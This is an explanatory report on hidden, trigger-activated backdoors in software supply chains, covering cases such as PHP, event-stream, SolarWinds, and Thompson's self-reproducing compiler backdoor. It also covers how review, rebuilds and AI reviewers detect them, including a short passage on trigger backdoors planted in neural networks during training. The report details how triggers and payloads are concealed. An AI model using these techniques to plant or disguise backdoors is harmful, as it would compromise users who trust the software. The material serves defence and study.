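# Conditional backdoors in software supply chains and how review, reproducible builds and release tests detect them

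## What a conditional backdoor is and where it can enter software

A conditional backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a program and that occurs only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger is an input or circumstance, such as a certain password, a string of characters in a web request, or a date. The payload is what the backdoor then does, often opening a command line with administrator rights. Without the trigger, the program works normally, so daily use and routine testing reveal nothing unusual.

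Attackers have planted such backdoors in widely used software, including the web programming language PHP and the file server vsFTPd, and several makers of home routers have shipped devices that contained them. An attacker can plant one without touching the victim's computer, because the backdoor arrives through the software supply chain, which is all the people, code, tools and servers that software passes through before it reaches its user.

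### A planted password

A backdoor can be very small. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a detection tool of the same name, describes a hypothetical attacker who alters sudo, the Unix command that lets a permitted user run another command under a different account, usually the administrator's. Sudo first asks for a password. One function in its source code passes the password to a checking routine and returns the routine's result, success or failure, to the rest of the program. Just before the return, the attacker inserts one comparison that changes the result to success if the password is "let_me_in", whatever the checking routine found.

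Anyone who knows the phrase now has full control of every machine that runs the altered copy. For everyone else, sudo still accepts right passwords and rejects wrong ones, and a tester who types random wrong passwords has almost no chance of entering the phrase.

*Backdoors*, a 2018 paper by Thomas and Francillon, divides every backdoor into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. The privileged state is a condition of the program in which the attacker can do what he otherwise could not. In the altered sudo, the input source is the password prompt, the trigger is the comparison with "let_me_in", and the payload is the single step that turns failure into success. The privileged state is the same one that an honest user reaches with the right password. The input source can also be something the attacker doesn't type, such as the system clock, in which case the backdoor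 opens for a set period and then closes.

Real cases are often almost as simple as the invented example. Thomas and Francillon analyse a D-Link router whose configuration page skipped the login for any browser that identified itself with a certain string. In its public catalogue of software weaknesses, MITRE uses the older word "trapdoor" for hidden code that responds to a special input (*CWE-510*). In another entry, on malicious code, it warns that one or two lines almost anywhere in an application can hide a serious attack.

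### Bugs, debug accounts and ordinary malware

A bug can give an attacker the same access as a backdoor, but a bug is unintentional. The classic example is the buffer overflow, in which a program copies input into a block of memory that is too small for it, and the surplus overwrites neighbouring data in a way that lets a careful attacker take over.

A forgotten debug account is harder to classify, because somebody did put it there. MITRE describes a device whose start-up code contains undocumented access features that the designer meant only for failure analysis. An attacker who extracts and studies the code can use these features to read and write the device's memory. Writers disagree about whether to call this kind of access a backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues call forgotten debug access an unintentional backdoor, while *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) reserves the term for mechanisms that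 meet three tests of intent, consent and access. A leftover account is not strictly a conditional backdoor, since nobody hid it for later abuse, but this distinction affects blame and makes almost no difference to the device's owner.

Ordinary malware does its harm on every run. In one of MITRE's examples, a developer adds a line to a payment program to email customers' card numbers to himself. Anyone watching the program's network traffic during a normal purchase can see the message being sent. A normal session with the altered sudo shows no sign of the backdoor.

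The definition therefore depends on intent, and code is poor evidence of that. Thomas and Francillon call a backdoor intentional when the code leads openly from trigger to payload, as it does in sudo. Where the path runs through what looks like a bug, they see no technical way to tell malice from accident, because an overflow planted deliberately can be identical to one left by mistake. If circumstances still suggest that the flaw was planted, they call it a deniable backdoor. The version history may show who added the lines and when, as in a failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003. An analyst can also compare two releases and ask whether the change had a legitimate reason. Both methods depend on human judgement, and Thomas and Francillon do not count either as proof.

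Even when an apparent backdoor is written in plain code, a reader can tell that somebody wrote it deliberately, but not necessarily why. Kokkonis and colleagues considered a set of hard-coded credentials in TRENDnet firmware, the software built into that company's devices, for their collection of real backdoors. They excluded the credentials after these proved to be a workaround for owners who had left their own credentials empty.

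### From the repository to the user's machine

Sudo, assumed here to be clean, reaches a user in several steps. Its programmers write source code, the form of a program that people can read, and keep it in a repository, which stores every change (a "commit") with an author's name, a date and a message. On most Linux systems, sudo uses a separate library called PAM to check passwords. Outside code that a program relies on is called a dependency. For each new version, the maintainers pack the source files into a release archive, often called a tarball, and put it on a download server.

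A Linux distribution such as Debian then copies the archive to a build server, where a compiler translates the source code into an executable, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run directly. The distribution wraps the executable in an installable package, which users download. Any file that a build produces, including an executable or a package, is called an artifact.

Hashes and signatures protect files as they move through the supply chain. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents with a standard formula. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. A signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a file, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

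*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) covers attacks at every stage from code contribution to package distribution. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), which builds on that work, counts 117 distinct attack vectors. Five entry points are enough to classify the backdoors this report covers.

The most direct way to insert a backdoor is a malicious commit. On 28 March 2021 an attacker pushed two of them to PHP's repository under the names of Rasmus Lerdorf, the project's founder, and Nikita Popov, one of its maintainers. The commits were disguised as typo fixes, according to Cybersecurity Help's *PHP maintainer releases update on PHP source code compromise*, but they made a web server execute code that a visitor sent in a request header if the header began with "zerodium". Popov (2021) first suspected a break-in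 at the project's own code server, but later thought that the user database might have leaked instead. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) note in *Not In My Git Yard* that the project caught the commits before they reached an official release.

An attacker can also replace the release archive without changing the repository. In 2011, the vsFTPd 2.3.4 archive on the download site contained a backdoor that opened a remote command line when a username included the characters ":)". Checking the signature revealed the tampering. *vsftpd in the news*, by Shnurapet, relays an alert from the program's author, Chris Evans, whose check of the file had returned "BAD signature". In *vsftpd download backdoored*, Solar Designer (2011) cited the case as a reason for maintainers to sign their archives and for distributions to "actually check the signatures". Volunteers at the distribution Gentoo checked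 a fresh download and found that it carried Evans's valid signature. Its hash matched the one that Gentoo had kept on file, unchanged, for six weeks, so Gentoo had most likely recorded the genuine file.

Dependencies multiply both dangers because every library has its own repository and releases. The relevant industry specification is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, and version 1.2, SLSA (2025), extended it to cover how source code is written and reviewed. SLSA cites event-stream as an example of a dependency attack, in which an attacker controlled an innocuous-looking dependency and published a malicious package of it with no matching change in the source. The xz backdoor of 2024 reached the remote-login program OpenSSH through a compression library. SLSA rates a package separately from its dependencies, so a high rating for sudo would not cover PAM.

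A backdoor can also enter on the build machine. In the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, the intruders installed a program on a build server. It checked every second whether Microsoft's build tool was running. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, when the tool was building SolarWinds' Orion product, the program compared one source file with a stored hash to make sure that it was the expected version and that replacing it would not break the build. The program then put a backdoored copy in the file's place before the compiler read it, and restored the original after the build ended, so a developer who opened the file later would have found clean code. SolarWinds then signed the product and sent it to customers, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported. Because the tampering came before the signing, the signature was valid and did not expose the backdoor as the vsFTPd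 signature had exposed an outsider's file.

Last, the compiler can add a backdoor while it translates clean source. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that it can keep doing so even after its own source no longer contains any trace of the malicious code. SLSA's list of known cases covers nearly every other stage but has no example of a subverted compiler.

### Three questions for any check

No single check covers all five entry points, because different checks test different things. A check can test whether the source code is benign, whether the artifact that users install is what the published source produces, or whether the new version behaves like the old one apart from the changes its developers intended. Confirming one of these does not confirm the other two.

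| Entry point | Is the program's own source benign? | Does the artifact correspond to the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious commit | No | Yes |
| Tampered release archive | Yes, in the repository | It matches the archive but not the repository |
| Compromised dependency | Yes | Perhaps; both questions arise again for the dependency |
| Subverted build machine | Yes | No |
| Subverted compiler | Yes | No, though a rebuild with the same compiler may give the same file |

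SLSA similarly distinguishes source integrity from build integrity, but its definition of source integrity does not require the source to be benign. It means that the code reflects its producer's intent, that the expected procedures were followed, and that nobody altered the code after it was accepted. A producer who intends harm can meet all three conditions, and SLSA's stated scope excludes organisations that make malicious software on purpose.

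The question about behaviour applies to every entry in the table, because a comparison of two versions does not depend on how the backdoor got in. The comparison does need something to observe, such as system calls, which are the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data. Given the wrong password "let_me_in", a clean sudo makes the calls that print an error message, while the altered sudo makes the calls that start a new process under the other account. On a million other wrong passwords, both versions make the same calls. They also behave identically if the older version already contains the same backdoor, so Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli recommend auditing the existing code separately before relying on comparisons between versions.

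AI models also reach their users through a supply chain, and they can carry conditional backdoors. Gallo, Carminati and colleagues, who study neural networks that detect malware, describe attacks during training that teach a network to misclassify any input containing a specific trigger. The shipped artifact is a file of weights, the numbers set by training, and the nearest equivalent to source code is the training data plus the code and settings of the training run. The same three questions apply: whether that material is free of planted triggers, whether it alone produced these weights, and whether an updated model behaves like its predecessor wherever its developer announced no change. Reading the artifact helps less than it does with sudo, where a patient expert can find the comparison with "let_me_in" even in the executable, because a network's weights contain no such line.

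## Why malicious changes pass code review

Most software projects rely on code review to keep malicious changes out of their source. A programmer proposes a change, often as a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove (the "diff") with a title and a description. Someone other than the author reads it, then approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections. The practice grew out of the formal inspection meetings of the 1970s. It is quicker and less formal, but Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues point out in *Less is More* (2022) that it also lacks the structure that had kept inspections reliable.

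An approval means that a reviewer read the change and found no reason to reject it. A user who concludes from this that the source is benign relies on four assumptions, any of which can be false: that the reviewer saw all the code that matters, that the code does what it appears to do, that the reviewer had the time and skill to spot a problem, and that the author was honest.

### Code outside the diff

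In the event-stream attack of 2018, the malicious code was in a dependency, outside the change that a reviewer would have read. Event-stream is a JavaScript library for handling streams of data. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* reports more than 1.5 million downloads a week and over 1,500 dependent packages. The library's creator handed the project to a volunteer known as right9ctrl, who in September 2018 released a version with one new dependency, flatmap-stream.

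The public repository of flatmap-stream held two innocent-looking files, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's case summary, *The event-stream vulnerability*. One was a compressed copy of the code, which programmers make to reduce loading time and people rarely read. In the package that users downloaded from npm, the main registry for JavaScript libraries, that compressed file contained extra code. At the time, npm did not require a package to match its public repository. Anyone reviewing event-stream would have seen one more dependency in a list, and a more careful reviewer who also read flatmap-stream's repository would have found nothing wrong.

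The attacker encrypted the payload in flatmap-stream, a dependency of event-stream, and it ran successfully only when a matching package was present, according to eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*. That package was Copay, a Bitcoin wallet made by BitPay. When built into any other application, flatmap-stream only performed its advertised function. The dependency went unnoticed for two and a half months, until a user named Ayrton Sparling reported that it looked strange. By then people had downloaded event-stream about 8 million times, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*. In *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), npm describes removing flatmap-stream and the affected version of event-stream, and taking over event-stream to prevent further abuse.

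Few reviewers have time to read every dependency in the form users receive it. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers name third-party libraries as one of the things that make security hard to check.

### Code that misleads its reader

A reviewer can also look at the malicious lines and misread them. In 2003 Linux developers kept their main repository in one version control system, BitKeeper, and offered a copy in another, CVS. On 5 November Larry McVoy, who worked on BitKeeper, noticed a change in the CVS copy that did not link to a record of approval. The change was not in the main repository. Someone had apparently broken into the CVS server and inserted it, according to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013). The intruder had attributed it to David Miller, a long-time kernel developer.

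The change added two lines to the function wait4, which a program calls to wait for something to happen. They look like a routine validity check that returns an error if the caller passes an unusual pair of options and its user ID is zero. In C, however, two equals signs compare values and a single one assigns a value. The intruder had written a single one, so when a caller passed that pair of options, which was the trigger, the kernel set the caller's user ID to zero instead of checking it. Zero is the user ID of the administrator's account, so the payload was administrator rights. C also treats the result of that assignment as false, so the line that returns the error never ran and the call went on as usual.

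McVoy had found the change without seeing what it did. When other developers on the kernel mailing list asked about the odd line, McVoy replied, "Good eyes, I missed that" (McVoy, 2003, *Re: BK2CVS problem*). The incident shows that an expert who already had reason to distrust two lines of code could read them and not see what they did. It doesn't show that kernel review would have failed, because no reviewer had approved the code.

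Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write C programs that look innocent and perform a given task, but covertly do something malicious as well. In 2015, the program had to compare two gamma-ray spectra, as a nuclear arms inspector might to confirm that a warhead contains fissile material. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reported more than 40 submissions, all "of high quality". The winning entry, by Linus Åkesson (2015), had only 66 lines in three files. The contest is good evidence that skilled programmers can hide malicious behaviour in a program short enough to read in full. It doesn't show how often reviewers would be fooled, because the judges know that every entry contains a trick.

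In both examples, a reviewer can at least see the deceptive code. *Trojan Source*, a paper Boucher and Anderson first released in 2021, describes an attack that makes code appear on screen in a different order from the one the compiler uses. Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, includes invisible characters that switch the direction of writing, so that a line can mix English with Arabic or Hebrew. An editor applies these characters when it displays a file, but a compiler processes the text in its stored order. By placing these characters inside comments or quoted text, an attacker can make part of a comment look like a security check to a reviewer. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in several languages, including C, C++ and C#.

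*Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the website for the paper, recommends that programming languages forbid unterminated direction characters in comments and quoted text, and that editors and code-hosting sites mark them visibly. A simple program can enforce that ban on every commit. No similar rule would catch everything in the Underhanded C entries, because they consist of ordinary code.

### How many flaws reviewers find

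Two online experiments by a group at the University of Zurich give some idea of what reviewers notice when the code is neither hidden nor disguised. In the first, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java without telling them that the subject was security. One version of the code allowed SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. The other accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, to the user's advantage. After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

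In the second experiment, *Less is More*, 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change with two flaws. The program wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, a hash function that attackers learned to break years ago. One group received no special instructions, and another was told at the outset to look for security problems.

| Planted flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
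|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 65 of 80, after a second look |
| Negative number accepted | 14 of 66 | 21 of 66, after a second look |
| Password written to a log | 1 of 33 | 19 of 41, in a separate group |
| MD5 used for passwords | 7 of 33 | 25 of 41, in a separate group |

Attention explains much of these results. Participants who missed a flaw often said they had been looking at structure, readability or correctness, and a few assumed somebody else would assess security. Asking participants to think about security greatly improved detection. Also giving them a checklist did not add a significant improvement, even when the researchers limited it to items relevant to the code under review.

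Detection also depends on skill. Participants caught the SQL injection far more often than the negative number, although both flaws come from failing to check input, and those who caught the SQL injection often said that it was common and easy to notice. Conditional backdoors have no standard appearance, so the lower detection rates are probably the better guide to how often reviewers would catch a well-disguised one. They might catch a crude one, like the comparison with "let_me_in" in sudo, more often than any of the four. The experiments could also understate detection in real review, because participants worked alone on unfamiliar code in return for a five-dollar donation to charity, whereas a maintainer usually knows the program and may have colleagues reading the same change.

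Reviewers have less and less time per change. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, reported that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026 (cited in Chen, Wang et al., *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, 2026). Part of the growth comes from AI agents that write code and open pull requests on their own. A developer who uses such a tool becomes the reviewer of its output, but *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) suggests that many do not act as one. In 14 observed coding sessions, only two participants caught security flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. One saw immediately that the generated code let any user edit another user's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there was anything else to worry about.

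### Authors who cannot be trusted

Reviewers give known colleagues more latitude than strangers, so an attacker benefits from using a colleague's name. The attacker behind the 2021 PHP commits used two such names. After maintainers reverted the first commit, the attacker restored the backdoor with a second, pushed under Nikita Popov's name as a revert of that revert. PHP's server let permitted users push changes directly, so maintainers could review the code only after it was in the repository. They reverted the second commit too (TechSpot, 2021).

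The project then moved its main repository to GitHub and required members to use two-factor login, according to CNCF's *Compromise of PHP's development team self-hosted Git server*. These measures make impersonation harder but don't stop a malicious author who uses his own account, like the new maintainer of event-stream.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tried to test how Linux would cope with such an author. In August 2020 they began sending the kernel's maintainers small patches that appeared to fix minor problems but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. They called these "hypocrite commits" and planned to warn the maintainers before anyone merged one. They sent five patches from two invented identities, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches*. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong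 account, and another was harmless because the planted bug did not work. The maintainers accepted none of the other three, although the bug was not always the reason.

The study became notorious for its ethics, because the maintainers had not agreed to take part and had spent time on patches that the researchers knew were bad. The researchers argued that they could not ask permission, because forewarned maintainers would have looked out for the patches. The Zurich experiments support them on that point, since a warning does change what reviewers find. But getting the consent of the project's leaders, who could have kept the study secret from individual reviewers, would have answered much of the objection.

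The dispute broke out in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, lost patience with patches from a separate Minnesota project and asked the community to stop accepting the university's work. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* distinguishes the two projects, which many accounts conflated. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that the later patches appeared to have been sent in good faith. It also asked the researchers to disclose every buggy patch and withdraw the paper. They apologised and withdrew it. The university's computer science department later called the hypocrite commits project "inappropriately designed" in a 2021 statement.

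LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes how developers re-reviewed the researchers' earlier kernel commits. The board's review found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel, according to technologyfeedburn (2021). Kernel reviewers stopped all three patches, so the affair does not prove that a stranger can slip a vulnerability into Linux, although people often cite it as proof. Three patches are also too few to estimate how often such an attempt would work.

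### Language models as reviewers

Early results from AI code review were poor, even though a language model can read every change without getting bored. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) ran GitHub's AI reviewer on code with known vulnerabilities. It frequently missed serious ones, including SQL injection, and commented mostly on style and spelling.

Chen and colleagues published a more demanding test in August 2026. They assembled 89 pull requests that each left a specific vulnerability in a real project, often by undoing or leaving out part of a genuine security fix. They scored separately whether the reviewer blocked the change and whether it named the vulnerability that made the change unsafe. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked 24 of the 31 changes they tested it on, but named the right vulnerability in only 16. In the other eight, it objected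 to something else, and a maintainer who fixed only that and merged the change would have let the vulnerability in.

CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 flaws that could be established from the changed files alone, but none of the seven that required consulting other files. PRGuard, Chen and colleagues' tool, first collects related code from across the repository, then proposes possible vulnerabilities and uses a separate model call to check each one against the code. With the open-weight model DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 22 of the same 31 changes and identified 22 of the vulnerabilities. This comparison may overstate PRGuard's advantage, because an earlier run of the tool with a different model had discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities. On 50 correctly fixed versions, PRGuard raised four or five false alarms, depending on the model.

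These tests used ordinary vulnerabilities, such as a missing permission check, with no secret trigger. The best measurements for planted backdoors concern executables. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source servers, compiled them and gave AI agents the executables with standard tools for analysing machine code. In most tasks, the agent had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. The testers considered these backdoors fairly easy for a human specialist to find.

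One failure resembles McVoy's. The testers had altered dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, to execute any command sent in a certain undocumented field. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and the instruction that ran the command, but did not check where the command came from and concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts.

False alarms were the bigger obstacle. Across all models, agents reported problems in 28% of the runs on clean executables. If two programs in 20,000 contained a backdoor, a detector that caught half of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 28% of clean programs would find one backdoor and raise about 5,600 false alarms. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, according to the benchmark's results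 page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the zero is based on very few clean files. The models listed there date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have come out since.

Giving the model two versions to compare helps. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 received summaries of the differences between a clean library and one containing the xz backdoor. GPT-5 correctly judged the changes malicious and ranked the relevant functions among the five most suspicious of the 79 that differed. But the attack had been public for over a year, so the model may have learned about it in training.

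Another way to cut false alarms is to require proof that a reported vulnerability is real. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) describes a system that hides a secret string where no attacker should be able to reach it. An ordinary program then checks whether the AI agent has retrieved the string, so the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. The equivalent for a conditional backdoor would be an input that demonstrably triggers it. Such an input would confirm that the backdoor exists, but an agent's failure to find one wouldn't show that the code is safe.

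### What review costs an attacker

Attackers' efforts to avoid code review suggest that it has some value even against a determined attacker. Whoever targeted Linux in 2003 altered a secondary copy of the source code, bypassing the approval process. The event-stream attacker kept the payload out of the public repository, and those behind the xz backdoor left a crucial part of theirs out of the repository too. Avoiding review takes extra work, such as breaking into a server, winning a maintainer's trust, or writing and maintaining a second package.

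Reviewers also raise security concerns in everyday work. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, examined 135,560 review comments from PHP and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found concerns about 35 of 40 categories of security weakness. Nobody knows how many attackers this has stopped or deterred, so it is easy to underestimate review. It is just as easy to overestimate it, because backdoors that passed review and remain hidden appear in no study.

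A malicious commit also leaves traces in the version history, even if the name on it is false, as Kokkonis and colleagues note. After the Minnesota affair, the kernel's developers used that history to find and recheck years of old contributions. In 2003 it exposed the backdoor when the scripts that exported changes from BitKeeper to CVS detected the unauthorised modification, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered*. Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* confirms that the code never went into a release. Because the scripts needed only a trustworthy copy to compare against, they would have caught the change however well the intruder had disguised it.

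## Compiler backdoors that leave no trace in source code

Reviewing a program's source code cannot catch a backdoor that a compromised compiler adds when it compiles the program. But anyone who read the compiler's own source code would find the lines that add the backdoor. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the text of his Turing Award lecture, explains how an attacker can delete those lines from the compiler's source and keep the backdoor.

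### The Air Force review of Multics

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document he could no longer identify. The document was *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), in which two officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described how they had broken into Multics. The Air Force wanted to use this operating system for secret and top secret work on the same machine.

Karger and Schell noted that an attacker who patches an executable leaves no trace in the source, but loses the patch as soon as somebody recompiles the program. A backdoor in the compiler would add the patch again at every compilation. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so the backdoor could also reinsert itself whenever somebody recompiled the compiler. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, and added that a foreign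 agent would consider even several hundred times as much to be a nominal sum.

The report only described this compiler backdoor. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell recalled that they had planted a simpler one in the Multics development system at MIT, and that the manufacturer, Honeywell, had shipped it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, although the report contained a hint.

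The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the Multics source code so that the Air Force could recompile the system itself. According to Multicians, a Multics history site, this gave some additional assurance but no guarantee. A compromised PL/I compiler could have put the backdoor into everything the Air Force recompiled, unless the Air Force wrote its own compiler from scratch.

### Three steps to a hidden backdoor

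Thompson began with a puzzle from his student days, which was to write a program that prints its own source code. A program that quoted itself in full would also have to quote the quotation, and so on. The solution is to store the text once, with a gap where the stored text itself belongs, and fill the gap while printing. In the one-line Python program `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`, the variable `s` holds the text, `%r` marks the gap, and the final command prints `s` with a quoted copy of `s` in the gap. Thompson pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of extra code and print that too.

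His next example was a compiler that "learns". The C compiler was itself written in C, which represents unprintable characters with short codes, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v` for the vertical tab, character number 11. The existing compiler rejects any source that uses `\v`, including its own, so the programmer first writes 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. He can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the new executable already contains the number. The source no longer contains 11, but every compiler built from it gets the number from the executable that compiled it.

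The attacker changes the compiler so that it checks what it is compiling. If the source is that of login, the Unix program that asks for a password, the compiler adds code that accepts a fixed password as well as the right one. If the source is the compiler's own, it adds the code for both changes, using the technique that lets a program print its own source. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the executable and restores the original source. Anyone who later compiles the clean compiler source with that executable gets another infected compiler.

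### Thompson's code

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, then asked for it and published it with detailed notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code dates from 1975 at the latest and consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

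The backdoor is in the preprocessor, the part of the compiler that prepares the source text before translation. It calls an added function, `codenih` ("nih" stands for "not invented here"), each time it reads a line. The function skips any tabs and compares the line with a few fixed strings.

One of these strings is `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the line in login that encrypts the password a user has just typed. When `codenih` finds this line, it appends a short piece of C that checks whether the password is "codenih". If so, the added code advances the two pointers that login is about to use for its comparison, so that the comparison succeeds. The password works for every existing account, including the administrator's.

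The function identifies the compiler by three matches in a fixed order:

- `av[4] = "-P";` is distinctive enough to show that the file is probably cc.c, the compiler's source. The function sets a counter and adds nothing yet.
- `while(getline()) {` begins the loop that reads the input. Many programs could contain this line, so the function acts on it only after the first match. It adds a call to `codenih`.
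- `fflush(obuf);` writes out the finished text. Here the function adds a call to a second function, `repronih`.

`repronih` is the self-printing program from the first step of the lecture. An array holds the backdoor's source as a list of character codes. The 20-line script fills in this list before the first compilation. When the counter shows that the file is cc.c, `repronih` prints the text that comes before the list, then the list, then the rest of the text. The next stage of the compiler receives this output as if it were the end of cc.c, although the file on disk doesn't contain the backdoor.

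A programmer could have found the added lines by asking the compiler to stop after preprocessing and print the output. Thompson guarded against this by making `codenih` check for that option first and add nothing if it is set.

Cox ran the code in an emulator of the sixth edition of Unix. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the infected one 12,918. When each compiled the same clean source, it produced a compiler the same size as itself. One more round removed a difference in an embedded file name, and the infected compiler then produced an exact copy of itself, so a plain rebuild would have seemed to confirm that the compiler was genuine. Cox then recompiled the login program from clean source and logged in as the administrator with the password "codenih".

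Cox also wrote a version of the backdoor for the modern Go compiler. It intercepts source text as the compiler reads it, changes "hello, world" to "backdoored!" in the programs it compiles, and reinserts itself when the compiler compiles its own source. The backdoor persisted after Cox discarded his edits and reinstalled the compiler from clean source. He had imagined that the attack would need complicated work on the compiler's internal representation of a program, and was surprised that replacing text was enough.

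### A copying bug at Bell Labs

Thompson tried the backdoor on colleagues by arranging for PWB, another Unix group at Bell Labs, to copy the infected compiler. Eventually the group's login program contained the backdoor too. Cox compared several accounts of what followed and concluded that the group became suspicious because the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. Thompson told Cox that a bug had been adding a zero byte to a string on every pass. Cox thinks the string must have been the array that holds the backdoor's source. Executables on that system always had an even number of bytes, so the file would have grown by two bytes every second compilation.

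Accounts differ on whether the group understood what it had found. Dennis Ritchie, Thompson's collaborator on Unix, wrote in an online forum message before the lecture, *Joy of reproduction* (1982), that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied a preprocessor executable from another system. Thompson said in 2023 that the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was. David Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), states that nobody ever detected it. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that the group saw a symptom and got rid of it without finding the cause. Reading the source code didn't help in any of them. The version of the backdoor that Cox published doesn't have the bug, so its size stays constant and the group would have had no such warning.

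### From the demonstration to the conclusion

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect a user from untrusted code. He did not set out the argument formally, but it needs four premises:

1. A computer runs the executable, so clean source protects the user only if the executable does what the source specifies.
2. A compiler can add behaviour to an executable that is not in the program's source.
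3. A compiler can pass this ability on to the next compiler built from clean source, so reading the compiler's source doesn't help either.
4. The user has no independent means of checking the executable.

The first premise is clearly true, and Thompson's code demonstrates the second and third, so even careful source review is insufficient. Review is still useful because an attacker without access to the compiler has to get malicious code past a reviewer.

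Thompson left only the fourth premise unstated, and he needs it for his broader moral that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". It was more plausible in 1984 than it is now. A user could in principle read the executable instead of the source, but Wheeler considers this impractical for something as large and changeable as a compiler. Thompson's demonstration also subverted the disassembler, which translates machine instructions into readable form, so that it hid the added code. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the trigger. Writing programs in an interpreted language, which runs without a separate compilation step, only moves the problem, because the interpreter is an executable too.

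Later work rejects the fourth premise, because a user can check the compiler with a second one from an unrelated source. This technique is called diverse double-compiling. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way. This refutes the broader moral but not the claim about source review.

The subtitle of Thompson's published lecture suggests another answer, that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more. This helps against a malicious author, but not when honest programmers distribute a backdoor without knowing it, as thousands may have done in the two best-known attacks of this type.

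### Induc and XcodeGhost

In August 2009 a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified a virus in programs written in Delphi, a development tool based on the language Pascal. According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, when someone ran an infected program, the virus looked for an installation of Delphi, versions 4 to 7. If it found one, it copied the source code of SysConst, a standard library, added its own code to the copy, and compiled it to replace the clean library. Then it deleted the altered source. Every program the owner then compiled in Delphi contained the virus.

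Induc only reproduced, and it had circulated for about a year before Alekseev noticed it. It reached the media player AIMP and the messaging program QIP. In *How clean is clean?* (2009), Roel Schouwenberg of the antivirus company Kaspersky wrote that the virus's code was highly visible in most infected files. He thought the industry had missed it because automated analysis revealed little on a machine without Delphi. By 19 August another antivirus company, ESET (2009), had more than 4,000 infected samples. These were malicious programs that their developers had unknowingly compiled with an infected copy of Delphi.

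ESET was almost certain that Induc's author knew Thompson's lecture. But Induc infects only a library, not the compiler's executable. One repair ESET suggested was to recompile SysConst from its original source with the same copy of the compiler. This removes Induc but would not remove Thompson's backdoor. Like an ordinary virus, Induc spreads only when somebody runs an infected program, in this case on a machine with Delphi.

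Securelist doubted that criminals would adopt the technique, because there were easier ways to attack people and a virus that did more would be easier to detect. Two years later, however, a new version had a harmful payload, though it still left the compiler's executable clean. Lipovský (2011) reports in *Win32/Induc.C* that it infected a different Delphi library, restored the library's source file afterwards and also spread through USB sticks. It then downloaded other malware, including a password stealer, from addresses hidden in the profile pictures of forum users.

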